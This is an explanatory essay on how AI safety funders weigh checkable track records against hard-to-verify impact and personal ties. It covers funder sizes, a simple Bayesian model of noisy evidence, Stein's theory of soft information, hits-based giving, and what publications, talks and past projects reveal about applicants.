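# Legible and illegible impact in AI safety funding: how funders judge track records, reputation and personal ties

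## Legible and illegible impact, and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Grants from foundations, funds and private donors pay for much of the work, including research groups, policy institutes, training courses and the salaries of people who work alone. To choose among applicants, a funder has to judge how much good each has done and is likely to do. People in the field call impact legible if it leaves evidence that an outsider can check, such as a paper or a completed project. They call the rest illegible, such as advice that rescued a colleague's project or an introduction that led to a new organisation. Funders and the people they fund disagree about how much weight each kind deserves.

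Suppose Ruth and Daniel each ask a fund for a year's salary. Ruth has published four papers and spoken at several conferences. Daniel has published nothing, but over three years he has commented on other people's drafts, persuaded two researchers to drop projects that were making no progress, and introduced a third to the person with whom she later founded an organisation. The grantmaker (the person who investigates and recommends grants, often not the one who approves them) can read Ruth's papers as soon as the application arrives, and so can a colleague who has never met Ruth. Neither can learn from the papers whether somebody else would have published the same results a few months later. They have mostly Daniel's own word for what he did. To learn more, the grantmaker has to call the people he helped, who may be his friends and may not know how much his advice mattered. If she once benefited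 from Daniel's advice herself, she knows more about him than she could learn from an application form, but her colleague still has to take her word for it.

### What makes impact legible

The terms "legible" and "illegible" impact come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Much of AI safety funding grew out of this movement. Its members call impact legible if people can measure it fairly easily and an accepted model connects the measure to a good outcome. For a charity, the usual measures are lives saved, years of healthy life gained and money raised. For a person, they are citations, degrees, jobs at respected organisations and even readers' votes on posts on the movement's own forum.

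Impact is semi-legible when it can only be measured roughly or when the model of how it leads to results is shaky. Examples include standing among one's peers, attention on social media, and a researcher's claim to have made progress. Impact is illegible when nobody can measure it or nobody agrees on how it leads to anything. For example, someone might help a friend through a depression, and the friend then finds a better job and gives more to charity. Or someone might attend a talk, which makes the speaker a little gladder to have done the work and a little more likely to do more. Both examples can at least be described, whereas in the hardest cases something went well and nobody can say why.

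By this standard, much of what looks legible in AI safety is only partly legible. Anyone can count Ruth's four papers, but her funder cares about whether the world gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, and there is no accepted model of how her papers affect that outcome.

Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, probably describes the danger better than the word "legible" does. Counting papers becomes harmful when applicants learn that papers win grants and write them in place of more useful work, or when funders forget that they wanted something other than papers. Giving credit for unseen benefits carries the opposite risk, because people can claim such benefits for almost any expense.

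The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its technical sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that governments could not easily tax, conscript or plan for a population they had little information about, so they imposed permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers. In one of his best-known examples, German forestry officials who saw a forest as a quantity of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first crop was excellent, but later yields fell because the officials' tables had left out the undergrowth and soil life on which the trees depended. Scott's governments changed what they governed to make it easier to measure. Effective altruists usually use "legible" in a milder sense, to mean that a stranger can understand and check a claim, and they aren't trying to control anyone.

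People inside the movement have also complained about the borrowed word. Dictionaries tie "legible" to handwriting and print, "legible impact" confuses well-read outsiders, and many writers use it where "clear" would do. That is a fair criticism of loose usage, but funders also need to know whether a stranger can check a claim, which "clear" doesn't cover. For example, "I persuaded her to change fields" is a clear claim that a stranger has almost no way to check.

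People arguing about illegible impact also tend to confuse whether an impact is real, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a particular funder knows about it. Daniel's introduction may have created an organisation, or the two founders may have been about to meet anyway. His counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him, and it is the same whether or not anybody ever finds out what it was. Exact measurements don't show that work had an impact, since one can count citations precisely for work that changed nothing. And even if a safety tool has thousands of documented users, its maker gets no credit from a funder who has never heard of it.

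Each gap calls for a different response. If the funder does not know about the work, a phone call or an open application round can fix that. If no measure of the impact exists, more calls will not help, and the funder has to use judgement. If the work had no impact, funding it out of sympathy for unseen work wastes money.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at the field's largest funder, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples, which he offered as arguable, included the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and export controls on chips. Most of these people's work would be illegible to an outsider who goes by publications, but it may be quite familiar to a grantmaker who talks to them every month.

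### Who pays

What one funder happens to know matters more when there are few funders, and AI safety has a single very large one. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. All donors together gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (bringing people into the field and helping them). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

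The figures for the other funders are less certain. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, compiles them and warns that many are best guesses from public information. Coefficient's row in the table comes from its own statement, and the other rows come from the bulletin.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
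| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | twice the growth in its published total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | an estimate, from $130M granted so far and a plan to give $1B across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $30M | an announced range of $20M to $40M |
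| Manifund | $6M | $6M | about $3M in the first half of the year |

Longview mainly advises rich donors and recommends grants for them to make. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs "AI Resilience" as one of three programmes. That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so the sum for AI safety alone is probably smaller than the figure in the table. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Manifund is an open platform that practises regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, is last in the bulletin at about $3 million. It has paid out more in the past, and it has not published a payout report in a long time.

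The bulletin counts a somewhat different set of grants and puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, nearly three quarters of what the listed funders gave that year. Coefficient's share of the expected 2026 total is about 56 per cent. The list counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leaves out government programmes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, roughly twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million would be a much smaller share of this wider total, between a fifth and two fifths, though the two figures may well cover different kinds of work. It seems safe to call Coefficient dominant among the specialist funders most applicants turn to, but its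 share of all AI safety funding is less certain.

In the same post, Coefficient called its share and Good Ventures' "concentrated" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It acknowledged that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety work more worthwhile, while a smaller fund was already paying for such work. But relying on other donors leaves some of the judgement with Coefficient, whose staff were then advising more than twenty of them on AI safety. A Coefficient grantmaker's opinion of an applicant can therefore influence how other donors spend their money. Within Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

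The funders also make grants of very different sizes, so different funders' opinions matter to different applicants. The bulletin's 2025 figures work out to an average grant of about $1.8 million at Coefficient, $390,000 at SFF and $26,000 at Manifund. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, with data up to 2024, shows a smaller but still wide gap between medians, with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for LTFF. Coefficient does support individuals through scholarships and career-change grants, but someone like Daniel, with no organisation behind him, is a more natural fit for the funders with the least to give.

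Donors from the AI companies may change how AI safety work is funded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Before the listing, Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the plan needed stockholders' consent, that the board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value, and that about a fifth of all shares would then serve public purposes. About half of the staff take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they give, according to Business Standard's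 *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Little of this money had reached AI safety groups by the end of 2026, and nobody knows how much will. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders' pledge covers charity in general, and Anthropic has suggested using its fund for things such as direct payments to parts of the population and help for workers affected by AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list. So far the listing has mostly changed what funders expect. Coefficient gives the coming money as one reason for expanding now, so that organisations have time to hire before it arrives.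 However, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that very few advisers are available to help the new donors decide what to fund.

Berger has said that he does not expect Coefficient to dominate what follows. But more donors need not mean more independent opinions. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* (Coefficient is also the outlet's main funder) traces the ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Nearly thirty employees had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but many of the new donors may still ask the same acquaintances for advice as the old ones did.

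### Two opposed complaints

Some critics argue that funders rely too heavily on visible track records. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* calls Open Philanthropy "Over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and urges it to hire people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit, without leaning on credentials. The reviewer also criticizes Manifund for choosing "high profile" regrantors, and suspects Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, of funding only academics with good credentials. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* objects that some funders "require extensive pre-existing track records", which shuts out anyone who is just starting. Both pieces are advocacy. The reviewer kept a public list of funders for years and has helped to raise about $2 million, but also holds firm views on which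 research deserves money and discloses that some of these funders have supported friends. The second piece is an appeal for donations to LTFF. Neither shows how often funders rejected good work because the applicant lacked a track record.

The opposite complaint is that funders rely on personal ties and intuition. In the discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a commenter observed that most of the independent AI safety researchers LTFF had funded in two successive rounds had "little to no online presence". The commenter would have chosen people who wrote good posts and comments on LessWrong, a public forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place. But the commenter admitted having little private information, and so could not tell whether the fund's managers had found talent the public had missed or had just backed people they knew.

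Descriptions of grantmaking lend the worry some support. 80,000 Hours explains that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, "gut feeling", conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, and that they seek out people who have worked closely with the applicant. Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, which must favour people its staff already know of. On Manifund, where regrantors publish their reasons, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young Sydney group, and said his view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". That may have been the best evidence anyone had about so new a group, and nothing suggests that the grant was a poor one. Most funders do not publish their reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their grants depend as heavily on colleagues' opinions.

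Both complaints can be true of the same funder, if it judges strangers by their publications and relies on friends' opinions of everyone else. Ruth then does well because of her record, and Daniel does well if a grantmaker knows him. Someone who does Daniel's kind of work in a city where no grantmaker has friends does badly by both standards. A funder can't easily address one complaint without inviting the other, because the nearest substitute for publications is the opinion of people it trusts, and without those opinions it is back to counting papers.

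## Why funders rely on evidence they can check

A funder may value papers and advice equally and still choose Ruth over Daniel, because its information about her is more accurate, quicker to gather, easier to explain to a colleague and harder to fake.

### Noisy evidence

Suppose that a grantmaker scores every applicant for quality, meaning the good that the applicant would do with a grant. She can't observe quality directly. She sees a signal, which is the true quality plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, and quality and error both follow a bell curve, there is a standard rule for her best estimate, which statisticians call the posterior:

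posterior = mean + weight × (signal − mean)

weight = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The mean is the average quality of all applicants. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. A noisier signal gets less weight, so the estimate stays closer to the mean.

Suppose quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the funding bar is 58. Ruth's papers give a signal of 65, and the error in such signals has a standard deviation of 5. The signal's weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8, so the estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62, and the funder pays her salary. Praise from Daniel's friends also gives a signal of 65, but the error in this kind of signal has a standard deviation of 15. The weight falls to 100 ÷ (100 + 225), or about 0.31, so the estimate is 54.6, and the funder turns him down.

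An applicant needs a signal of 60 to reach the bar with evidence like Ruth's, and 76 with evidence like Daniel's. If half the pool had each kind of evidence, and the two halves were equally good, the funder would support about 19 per cent of applicants with evidence like Ruth's and 7 per cent of those with evidence like Daniel's. To an outsider, that gap would look like prejudice against unseen work, even though the funder had made the best estimate it could of each person. The funder would still make mistakes, because Daniel has about a one in three chance of being above the bar and Ruth has about a one in five chance of being below it.

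The rule hurts people with noisy evidence only when the bar is above the average applicant. If the bar were 45 and both applicants had a disappointing signal of 40, the funder would reject Ruth, whose estimate would be 42, and fund Daniel, whose estimate would be 46.9. But a funder that rejects most of its applicants has a bar above the average.

The example also depends on Ruth's evidence being much more accurate than Daniel's. Evidence can mislead a funder because the applicant did not do what he claims, or because he did it and it helped nobody. Publication removes most of the first error but little of the second. Suppose the first error is 2 points for Ruth and 9 for Daniel, and the second is 12 for both. Because the variances of independent errors add, Ruth's total error is about 12.2 points and Daniel's is 15. The funder's estimate for Ruth drops to 56, the estimate for Daniel stays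 at 54.6, and neither gets a grant. Noise therefore justifies a strong preference for papers only if papers are a good guide to the benefit the funder wants, which is an open question in AI safety.

The grantmaker could also try to improve Daniel's signal by collecting more references. Nine references with an error of 15 each would together be as accurate as one signal with an error of 5 if their errors were independent. That is unlikely if the nine referees are friends.

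### The cost of a grantmaker's time

Few people are available to collect those references. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and expressed low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring jobs brings the number to perhaps 70 to 90.

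A grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year and directs $20 million in that time averages about $11,000 an hour. At that rate, a $50,000 grant should take her four and a half hours. If she spends 20 hours on it, she uses time in which she would normally direct $222,000.

That comparison overstates the loss, because money she doesn't get to this week is still available next month. The funder loses only the improvement her attention would have made to other grants. If her attention makes grants 10 per cent more effective, 20 hours of it are worth about $22,000. That is nearly half of a $50,000 grant, but only about 1 per cent of a $1.8 million grant, the average size at Coefficient in 2025.

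Grantmakers' time may soon become scarcer relative to the money they give out. The funders are expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, or $30 million to $60 million for each full-time grantmaker if their number stays the same. The former Coefficient employee guessed that a third of the job was work other than making grants, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos.

The same person regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking (seeking out or creating projects to fund). This account comes from an appeal for more people to become grantmakers, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage, but had also seen it first-hand.

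When funders are short of time, applicants like Ruth have an advantage, because checking that a paper exists takes a minute and a specialist can form a view of it in an afternoon. Tracing and calling the people Daniel helped takes far longer, and most of that work is the same whether he asks for $50,000 or $5 million. He is most likely to apply to funders that make small grants, and they are the least able to spend that much time on an application.

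She doesn't have to refuse all such work, though. Extra hours are most useful when they could change the decision. Daniel's estimate is just under the bar and very uncertain, so a few calls might well raise it above the bar. An applicant with equally noisy evidence and an estimate of 45 has only about a 6 per cent chance of being good enough, so calls about her would nearly always confirm the rejection.

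Small grants can also lead to much larger projects. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of some Stanford students, which grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. A funder that allocated its time strictly by grant size might have neglected it. But nobody has published a list of the side projects that received as much attention and failed.

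### Persuading the person who approves

A grantmaker who makes the calls and comes to believe in Daniel still has to convince whoever approves the grant. The former Coefficient grantmaker says a grant can look obvious to someone who has spent months in one area but not at all obvious to a chief executive with many other duties. Much of the job is making the case to people who have no time to investigate for themselves.

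Economists have studied the same difficulty in companies. The best-known account is Jeremy Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, a 2000 working paper published in a journal in 2002. Stein calls information soft if only the person who gathered it can verify it directly. A loan officer may believe that the head of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking, but he can't prove it in a report to his superiors. Hard information, such as the income on a mortgage applicant's tax returns, means the same to anyone who reads it. Stein took the idea of soft information from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote about knowledge that can't be put into statistics and so never reaches a central authority.

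Stein imagines a firm with a chief executive and two managers. Each manager has two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. The firm has four units of capital, and no project can use more than two. A manager who works harder is more likely to discover which of his projects are good. But all managers want as much capital as they can get, so each will claim that both his projects are good, and the chief executive learns nothing from their claims alone.

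If each manager has two units to spend, research is worthwhile because he can put both units into the better project. Stein suggests plausible returns of 0.05 for one unit in a bad project, 0.10 for one unit in a good project and 0.19 for two units in a good one. With those numbers, knowing which project is which raises a manager's expected return by 0.02.

Now suppose that the chief executive can move capital between the managers, using her own rough information about each division. If one division looks excellent, she gives it all four units. The other manager then has nothing to spend, so he can't use what he has learned. Even if her rough information is always correct, the value of his research drops from 0.02 to 0.015, so he does less of it.

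Hard information has the opposite effect, because a manager who can prove his projects are good gets more capital and can keep quiet if the news is bad. When he can nearly always prove what he finds, research is worth more than ten times as much to him as when he had two guaranteed units. Stein concludes that hierarchies do well with hard information but badly with soft information, which becomes harder to use with each extra layer of management.

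In an extension of the model, managers choose which kind of information to look for. They produce too many well-documented reports, even where soft information would have served the firm better, because they need proof to win capital. Stein compares them to a university department head who has already decided to offer someone tenure and collects outside letters to convince a dean who knows less about the case. A grantmaker who asks for references after making up her mind is doing much the same.

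A grantmaker's word is more credible than that of Stein's managers. She may care more about the field than about the size of her own budget, and a superior who has worked with her for years can learn how good her judgement is. But if she spends 20 hours on Daniel and then fails to persuade her superior, she has wasted those hours, and next time she may prefer to propose an applicant like Ruth.

Small-business lending can test the theory because it often depends on soft information. In *Does function follow organizational form?*, Allen Berger, Miller, Stein and two colleagues (2005) matched 1,131 American firms with fewer than 500 employees to the banks that had made their most recent loans. Firms choose their banks, so a simple comparison of large and small banks could mislead. For example, a founder with a business degree might get a better hearing at a large bank and also prefer to deal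 with it by phone. The researchers therefore relied on differences in bank size that the firms had not chosen, which came from the typical size of banks in the local market and from how freely each state had allowed banks to open branches.

They compared a bank with $163 million in assets to one with $7.69 billion. At the larger bank, the expected distance between the firm and its branch was more than twice as great, and the chance that they dealt mainly by phone or post rose from 15 to 38 per cent. The expected length of the relationship fell from 8.8 years to 4.5, and the chance that the bank was the firm's only lender fell from 74 to 27 per cent. Firms that kept financial records tended to borrow from larger banks. Firms whose location forced them to use a large bank were more likely to pay their suppliers late, which suggests that they had trouble getting credit.

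These findings fit Stein's theory, but the researchers observed lending habits rather than soft information itself. When they controlled for distance, the effect of bank size on phone and postal dealings fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Berger and colleagues also acknowledge that ownership could instead explain the findings, because managers of small banks often own much of the bank and so have more to gain from judging borrowers well.

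The comparison with AI safety funders is looser still, since even Coefficient, the richest of them, usually requires only one approval besides the investigator's. In Stein's model, an organisation of any size makes worse use of soft information when someone else can overrule the person who gathered it. A small fund whose committee votes on every application could therefore be worse at using a grantmaker's private knowledge than a large one that lets her decide.

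### Exaggeration, fraud and favouritism

Even a grantmaker who can approve grants alone has to worry about being misled. Ruth would be foolish to invent a fifth paper, because anyone can look for it. But Daniel could say he talked four researchers out of bad projects when he talked to only two, and the grantmaker would probably never find out.

Exaggeration also hurts honest applicants. If applicants usually add about 10 points to claims that nobody can check, a careful funder will deduct 10 points from all such claims. Daniel's honest 65 then counts as 55, and the funder's estimate of him falls from 54.6 to 51.5. He can avoid this only by exaggerating too or by finding evidence that a stranger can check.

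Outright fraud may be uncommon. The former Coefficient grantmaker found the great majority of people honest and well-meaning, and met far fewer attempts at deception than expected, but warned that some "grifters" exist. However, a grantmaker can count only the attempts she notices. Checkable evidence doesn't prevent exaggeration either, since Ruth can list her four papers truthfully and still overstate how much they matter.

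A record also guards against the grantmaker's own bias. If she recommends a friend who has published, her colleagues can read the papers and disagree with her. But they can't check a recommendation of Daniel based on advice that once helped her. They can't tell whether she has seen something others missed or just likes him, and she may not be sure herself. Written evidence also protects an honest grantmaker from the suspicion of favouring her friends.

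### How far large gains excuse weak evidence

In *Hits-based giving*, a statement of how Open Philanthropy meant to work, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defended acting on weak evidence when the possible gains are large enough. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder that wants to do the most good should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail.

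Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes, or "hits", account for much of the good that philanthropy does. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that looking back at famous successes could hide many failures. He also argued that strong evidence usually takes sustained, well-funded effort to produce, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for.

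This is a good answer to the problem of noise if hits are rare and valuable enough. The estimate for Daniel is lower than the one for Ruth, but also less certain, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points against her 4.5. Suppose people with a true quality above 75 produce a hit and everyone else achieves nothing. Daniel then has about a 0.7 per cent chance of a hit and Ruth about 0.2 per cent, so he is the better choice. If the threshold is 70, their chances are nearly equal, and if value rises steadily with quality, Ruth is the better choice. Nobody knows which of these cases best describes AI safety.

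The calculation also leaves out projects that do harm, and it assumes that the grantmaker's errors average out. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an undated rewrite of Karnofsky's essay, says the organisation suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It treats this, along with the real costs of failed bets, as a practical reason to favour safer grants even when a riskier one looks better in theory. *How many hits does hits based giving get?*, a later proposal to study how often the approach succeeds, described it as one in which 90 per cent of grants have no impact. Karnofsky had said only that the funder would accept such odds, and Coefficient now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as it predicted.

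Hits-based giving saves funders little time, and it takes more time when done well. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to understand a field's issues, organisations and people deeply, either by doing a great deal of work itself or through a trusted relationship with somebody who had. The second option takes less work, because a funder can choose a specialist once and then rely on her judgement for many grants. But it helps Daniel only if the specialist, or someone she trusts, knows him.

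Karnofsky had a better answer to the difficulty of persuading superiors. He worried that staff would avoid a good grant because the case for it depended on "diffuse, hard-to-summarize information", which is close to what Stein means by soft information. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and other people wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Senior leaders at Coefficient Giving still have to approve grants formally, but they often defer to the staff who know a cause best, and experienced staff can approve some grants themselves. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days. Stein's model gives a reason to expect such freedom to encourage research, and regranting provides even more of it.

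The argument for hits is weakest against concerns about exaggeration and favouritism. A large possible gain is no reason to believe the person who promises it, and a funder that rewards large promises will attract more of them. Karnofsky wrote that he shared a house with people who had similar interests, and that a rule against taking advice or requests from friends would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He argued that if a few projects do most of the good, missing even one of them could be too great a loss. This argument is strong only if the best projects come from a funder's friends, and a funder that talks mostly to its friends will struggle to find out whether they do.

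As safeguards, he proposed that staff disclose their connections to the decision-makers, look for opposing views, try to understand the issues without relying on friends, ask themselves how a relationship might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. Only disclosure and consultation bring in the judgement of someone other than the person who may be biased. Outsiders can check very little of this. Since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it works with.

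In its rewrite, Coefficient remains willing to fund unproven ideas but asks for more evidence that a stranger could check. It now tries to support only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and looks for people with strong track records because, it says, past performance predicts future results. An output is easier to show than an impact. A researcher with a speculative idea can promise a paper without proving that it will matter. Daniel could promise to comment on thirty drafts, but Coefficient would learn almost nothing from that number about whether his comments were any good.

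## Reading a track record: publications, talks and past projects

Several AI safety funders have published their criteria for choosing applicants. Nearly all of them list a track record, meaning past work that the applicant can show, but few strictly require one. How much it matters depends largely on what the applicant wants the money for.

### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six main considerations: a theory of change (a plausible account of how the project would make an AI catastrophe less likely), the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of what could go wrong, and the project's cost-effectiveness and scale. Applicants were to spend no more than an hour on the first form, which Coefficient judged mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. For track record,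 Coefficient accepted either a history of managing similar projects well or "evidence of promise for future success".

Coefficient asked for a stronger record when a grant would give the recipient more freedom. An organisation that wanted general support, which it could spend as it liked, needed a proven record and plans close to its earlier work. Coefficient also looked for signs that the organisation managed money responsibly and finished projects on time and within budget. It normally expected the leader of a research project to have a record of high-quality research, but would consider someone without one if the project was especially promising and well defined. Named advisers could help make up for a newcomer's lack of a record. For a training programme, a compelling case could do the same.

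A funder that pays for a project can judge the plan as well as the person. General support comes with less of a plan, so the funder has to rely more on what the organisation has already done.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which expected to spend about $40 million on technical research, was more welcoming to newcomers. It encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. The organisation had seen many researchers move into safety from other fields and do useful work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning listed publications as only one kind of relevant experience, alongside a background in machine learning, an app with many users and practice in forecasting.

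*Our grantmaking process* describes how the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team had earlier made grants through LTFF, evaluates applications. The fund's managers favour people who have already done valuable work, especially in the area of the application. They are also "very open" to people with no experience in AI safety who show other signs of promise, though they don't say what those signs are.

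| Funder and subject | Where a record matters most | What a newcomer can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | New organisations, which face a higher bar | A good idea in one of the listed research areas |
| Coefficient Giving, governance | General support for an organisation | A well-defined project, ideally with named advisers |
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning | All applications, but many kinds of experience count | Relevant skills without academic credentials |
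| ARM Fund, AI risk | Work in the same area as the application | Signs of promise from outside AI safety |

Even a single funder can vary its approach. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences of their own, made the record of the people involved a main criterion. But its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, invited new teams and new organisations to apply. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* included a new track for people early in their careers, who might otherwise have had to compete with established researchers.

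What counts as a good record also depends on the work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* called in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and Astralis wanted proposals from "researchers, writers, builders and conveners". Ruth's four papers would be a good record for a researcher, but little evidence that she could get officials from several governments to meet.

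Published criteria don't show how funders apply them. Coefficient Giving said that it assessed governance applications "holistically" but didn't say how much weight each criterion carried. Nor does an invitation to newcomers show that many of them get grants. *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient's public call for founders with "a strong track record", also said that many of the best leads would probably come through scouts, referrals and networking.

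### What each kind of evidence shows

Ruth's four papers show that she can finish research and explain it, but not how much of the research was hers. If each paper has five authors and the grantmaker divides the credit equally, Ruth gets credit for 0.8 of a paper, which is less than someone who wrote one alone would get. But she might have had the main idea for all four, or she might have run a few experiments for each.

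The order of the names is an unreliable guide to who did what. In many fields the first author did most of the work, but some groups list authors alphabetically. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to study how to make advanced AI safe, did this when it announced its launch on a forum, except that it put its leader first because a post from a new account would have had to wait for a lengthy screening. The grantmaker would learn more by asking Ruth which decisions in each project were hers and then asking a co-author the same question. For software projects, the code's history may also show who wrote what.

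Publication in a respected journal or conference saves a grantmaker some reading, because specialists have already checked the paper. But reviewers usually judge whether a paper is sound and interesting to their field, not whether it makes AI safer. They also make mistakes, and authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. A weak paper with a one in five chance of acceptance at each conference has a 59 per cent chance of getting into at least one of four. Ruth's list of publications would include the acceptance and leave out the rejections. If the grantmaker can't judge the work herself, paying a specialist to read Ruth's best paper would be more useful than looking up where it appeared.

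Papers may also be getting weaker as evidence of technical skill. Resolution argues that AI systems can now run experiments and make some progress in mathematics, but that the best human researchers are still better at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. If so, the number of papers Ruth has written since late 2025 matters less than whether she chose good problems.

An invitation to give a talk shows that an organiser thought people would want to hear the speaker. The organiser may have studied her work carefully, or may have known her at university and needed someone at short notice. Talks tend to cover work the speaker has already published. If Ruth's talks were all about her four papers, a grantmaker who counts both is counting the same work twice. Neither Coefficient's criteria for governance and forecasting nor ARM Fund's criteria mention talks. A talk is better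 evidence when the project depends on speaking well, as a course does, and a recording lets the grantmaker judge the speaker directly.

Blog and forum posts go through little selection before they appear, and votes and views mostly measure popularity, so the grantmaker has to assess the posts' quality herself. But she can also see how the author reasons, how he responds to critics and whether his timestamped predictions came true.

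Public work can be valuable even when it doesn't look like research. Under LTFF, the ARM Fund team were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The team made the first grant partly to find out whether such videos could work, and now consider it one of their better grants. They credit Miles's work with giving hundreds of thousands of new people accurate information about AI risk. Anyone can use the public view counts to estimate roughly how many people watched, but the counts don't measure how many acted differently as a result. The team also picked this example from years of grants, so we can't infer from it how often similar grants succeed.

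A job at a respected organisation shows that an employer chose the applicant, usually after learning more about him than a funder will. If he stayed for years and gained responsibility, the evidence is stronger, because the employer had time to notice if hiring him was a mistake. But a job title doesn't show what he achieved. He may also have got the job through friends who now recommend him to the funder, in which case the job and the recommendations are partly the same evidence.

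Completed projects are most informative when they resemble the proposed one. The grantmaker can compare the original plan and budget with what happened. An old grant application is especially useful because the applicant wrote down their goals before knowing the results. But a project can finish on time and within budget without being worthwhile. For example, someone could run the same course every year without helping any of the students.

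Some work can't appear in a public record. Company staff sign confidentiality agreements, policy advisers often give advice in private, and a researcher may keep quiet about a security flaw that others could exploit. ARM Fund's managers worry about work that speeds up AI progress, so they would have good reason not to penalise a researcher for withholding a result that might do so. A funder could ask to see such work in confidence, or ask someone with access to confirm that it exists and assess it. If neither is possible, the funder has learned nothing, good or bad, about the applicant's ability from that period.

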